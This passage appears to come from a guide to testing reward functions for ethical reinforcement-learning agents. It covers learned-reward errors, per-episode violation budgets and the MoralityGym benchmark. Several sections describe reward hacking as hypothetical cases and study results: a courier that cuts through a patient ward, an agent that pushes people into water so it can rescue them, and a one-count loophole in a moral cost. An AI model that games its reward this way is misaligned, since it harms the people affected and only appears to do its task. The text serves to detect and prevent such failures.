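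When a designer has no trusted reference reward to measure distance from, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, on the grounds that the largest group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This helps against random errors, but it fails if every method learned from the same recordings and picked up the same misleading cue, such as the green lamps.

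### How a reward that is 99% accurate can train the worst behaviour

Suppose the courier can choose among 101 routes. People would score the long route 5 and another 99 routes 0, and the learned reward matches these scores. On the last route, the courier moves at walking pace through a crowded ward and brushes against frail patients. People would score this route −40, but the learned reward scores it 6 because it detects collisions by peak acceleration and misses these contacts.

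| | Chosen at random, as before training | Chosen by the trained courier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips through the ward | 1 in 101 | All |
| Average error of the learned reward | 0.46 | 46 |
| Average score that people would give | −0.35 | −40 |

When the designer compares the long route with each of the other 100, the reward gets 99 comparisons right, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.98. Yet the courier learns to take the one route that the reward gets wrong, because the error gives that route the highest score. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set shows only that a reward is accurate on the kind of data in the set.

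The loss from optimising a learned reward is at most its error on the truly best option plus its error on the option the agent chooses. A low average error does little to limit either one, because all of the error can be on a single option. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an average error below about 0.01 with 101 routes, and below a millionth with a million routes.

This happens with real learned rewards too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the researchers trained a reward on 52,326 comparisons. It did about as well on held-out comparisons as on the training ones, but agents that optimised it performed very badly on the true task. Poor training can't explain this, because the learned reward scored those agents above agents trained on the true reward.

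When a trained agent misbehaves, a designer can use the same comparison to diagnose the problem. The reward is wrong if it scores the agent above a policy known to be good. If it scores the agent lower, the reward may be fine and the training has failed.

A designer who picks 20 of the 100 alternatives at random for comparison will miss the ward route 80% of the time. A quicker method is to use a planner or a large batch of random trajectories to find the options with the highest learned scores, then have people judge those. In this example, the ward route would be the first one they judged. The search can still miss options that a trained agent later finds, so people should also judge the agent's own behaviour.

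Good behaviour in a trained agent does not prove that the reward is right, either. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states A, B and C in that order, and an agent whose reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, a courier whose reward ranks the long route first, the fast route second and the exit-blocking route last would behave well until cleaners closed the long route, and would then take the fast one. The designer should therefore retest the agent with the best option removed.

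### Counting violations episode by episode

Once an agent is trained, the designer runs it many times and counts how often it breaks each rule. Averages summarize these counts poorly because they hide how the violations are spread across runs. For example, two couriers might each block an exit ten times in 100 shifts, one of them once in each of ten shifts and the other ten times in a single shift. Both average 0.1 blockages per shift, and both average 1 over their worst ten shifts, so the designer needs the full list of counts to tell them apart.

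*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compares four training methods in Craftax, a survival game. The methods are fixed penalties that can also end the episode, a weighted sum of game score and violations, a penalty that adjusts itself to keep average violations below a cap, and a violation budget for each episode. In the No Killing dilemma, harmless animals are an easy source of food, and an agent trained only on the game score kills at least one animal in 95% of episodes. When the researchers plotted average game score against average violations, all four methods lay on the same curve.

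The budget method scores each complete episode. With v killings and a budget of one, the score is

sigmoid(12 · (1.5 − v)) · game score − v.

One killing barely lowers the game score, but a second removes nearly all of it. A weighted sum would instead subtract the same total for ten violations whether they happen in one episode or in ten. So that the agent can learn the limit on killings, the program rewards it at each step with the change in the game score and lets it observe its running totals.

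| Method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison with the weighted-sum agent is somewhat unfair, because that agent's higher game score came with nearly twice as many violations overall. Part of its longer tail therefore reflects a higher average. The budget agent's advantage over the self-adjusting penalty is small in this dilemma but larger in a second one, about cutting too much wood. There, the budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the self-adjusting agent. Each setting had only three training runs, and one run in the second dilemma collapsed.

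An agent can also keep to its budget and still behave badly. The budget agent killed an animal in roughly half its episodes, because the budget allowed one killing and the agent gained from it. A designer who would not accept that has to set the budget at zero. In the study, this lowered the game score to 30.9, a drop about as large as the other methods had when they nearly eliminated violations.

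Craftax's built-in achievement flags can hide violations because they record only the first killing of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that kills ten cows looks the same as one that kills a single cow. The researchers instead counted every death. They also switched off the penalties and early endings during evaluation, because stopping an agent after its first violation would prevent it from committing more.

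### MoralityGym and its score

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a public test for agents that have to follow ranked norms. It contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which the agent must reach a goal square while trolleys run towards people, animals or robots. The agent can pull levers, push bystanders and sometimes sacrifice itself. The task reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −100 if the agent comes to harm. This reward doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else, so moral behaviour has to come from something other than the task reward.

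A Morality Chain ranks the norms. Each norm has a label, a priority number, a mark showing whether it prescribes or prohibits a behaviour, and a function that measures how far a policy exhibits that behaviour. The policy's score on the norm is this measure if the behaviour is prescribed, or 1 minus the measure if it is prohibited, so 1 is always best.

The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has weight 1, and every other norm has weight

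(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference that counts. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. An improvement of 0.01 on one norm then outweighs any change on all the norms below it.

One scenario shows how much this hides. Five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and only a bystander dies if it pushes that bystander onto the track. The chain ranks "do not harm anyone personally" above "minimise deaths".

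| Action | Score on personal harm | Score on deaths | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

The order matches the chain, but two additional deaths change the score by only 0.002, so pulling the lever and doing nothing both score 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. With three norms, going from the worst to the best possible performance on the lowest norm changes the score by only 0.00005. Readers therefore need the separate score for each norm, which the benchmark also reports.

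The default evaluation is also too imprecise for this score. It estimates each norm's score from 100 episodes, so a single violation of a yes-or-no norm lowers that norm's score by 0.01, which is enough to outweigh everything ranked below that norm. As with rare collisions, the ranking of two agents can therefore depend on luck.

Rosen and colleagues tested five agents with four chains. One chain minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. Another puts avoiding personal harm above minimising total harm for each of these groups. The other two add a norm against harm to the agent itself. The table summarises the 14 published combinations of chain and scenario, with averages calculated from the individual results.

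| Agent | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus a weighted moral cost | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, which caps the moral cost | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Self-adjusting penalty on the moral cost | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The agent trained only on the task did worse than random actions in 12 of the 14 cases, probably because it went straight to its goal, while a random agent sometimes reached the lever by chance. The self-adjusting penalty did hardly better than task-only training. In one scenario, random actions scored 0.96 and beat constrained policy optimisation, so a high score there doesn't indicate moral competence.

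Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-training methods often fail on ranked norms. The winning method had an advantage because its moral cost uses the same weights as the final score. Its success shows that an agent can learn from a strongly weighted penalty in a small grid where norms conflict in nearly every episode, but it provides little evidence about rare harms.

The moral cost also has a loophole, because breaking a norm about an event, such as pushing someone, adds to it only the first time in an episode. After one push, further pushes add nothing under that norm, and the evaluation may not count them either if it records only whether a push occurred. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict chain cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

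### An agent that pushes people in to rescue them

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but goes against the intention behind it, and it can happen with moral rewards too. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives an example using Baum and colleagues' delivery agent, which has to cross a bridge. The agent should rescue people who fall into the water, so a natural choice is to reward it for each rescue. Dargasz predicts that this would probably teach the agent to push people in to rescue them. She therefore chose a different reward and did not test the prediction.

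Rewarding an agent for each rescue can favor one that puts people in danger so it can rescue them. Suppose each rescue earns 10 and two people fall into the water by accident during a shift. An agent that rescues both earns 20, while one that also pushes in five others and rescues all seven earns 70. Many of the usual checks would miss this problem.

| Check | Would it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|
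| Stated constraint: rescuing a drowning person beats ignoring them | No. The reward ranks these two correctly. |
| Held-out comparisons of ordinary recordings | No. Nobody in them pushes a person in and then performs a rescue. |
| Pairs near a moral boundary | Only if one pair contrasts a person who fell with a person whom the agent pushed. |
| Distance from a trusted reward | Yes, if the trusted reward penalises pushing and the sample contains pushes. |
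| Search for the highest-scoring behaviour | Probably, since pushing and rescuing repeatedly scores higher than anything else. |
| Counting rescues or drownings after training | No. The agent performs many rescues and nobody drowns. |
| Counting pushes in each episode | Yes. |

A simple additional test would catch it before training. Pushing someone in and pulling them out leaves everyone where they started, so the agent should gain nothing from doing both, but here it gains 10. The same test applies wherever an agent is rewarded for good deeds that it can create the need for, as in Chaput's example of hoarding energy to give it away. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' apple-gathering game passes, because the agent loses 1 for taking an apple from the donation box and gains only 0.7 for putting it back.

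Dargasz instead rewards the agent only when the last person leaves the water, so pushing in a second person during a rescue just delays the reward. But if the water is empty, the agent can still get the reward by pushing someone in and rescuing them. Her design reduces this danger by giving the rescue policy control only when someone needs rescuing. A courier with a single policy and a single reward would lack this protection.

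Subtracting 1 from the agent's reward for every step that each person spends in the water would be safer. The agent then loses 10 for a push followed by a ten-step rescue, and a quick rescue after an accident still scores higher than a slow one. The penalty has to continue after a person drowns, or the agent could reduce it by letting people drown.

Dargasz observed a milder mismatch in her experiments. Her reward penalised the agent only for pushing someone off the bridge, so the agent learned to cross while other people were on it, without hitting them. The program acting as moral judge required the agent to wait until the bridge was clear. Both behaviours follow the rule against pushing people, but they reflect different interpretations of what the rule requires in practice. Counting pushes would not reveal such a difference, so someone who understands the purpose of the rule has to watch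 the agent.

The table below lists the most common signs of trouble, with the cause to look for first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A stated constraint fails although the reward once satisfied it | Later smoothing, shaping or a different discount factor | Recompute the returns with the agent's settings, and set the potential to zero at every ending |
| The order is wrong only near a boundary | The smoothing is too wide | Make the reward steeper there, or move the line outwards |
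| Held-out accuracy is high, but the agent behaves badly and outscores a known good policy | The reward relies on a misleading cue or omits a harm | Add comparisons that separate the cue from the harm, including the agent's own behaviour |
| The agent behaves badly and scores below a known good policy | Training failed | Add potential-based shaping or spread the scores further apart |
| The averages are good, but a few episodes are terrible | The reward lets good episodes make up for bad ones | Score whole episodes against a budget and let the agent observe its running count |
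| The agent creates problems and then solves them | The reward pays for repair without charging enough for the harm | Make every round trip of harm and repair cost something |
| The agent does nothing | Even the smallest achievable risk costs more than the task earns | Set a tolerance for risk and recompute the penalties |
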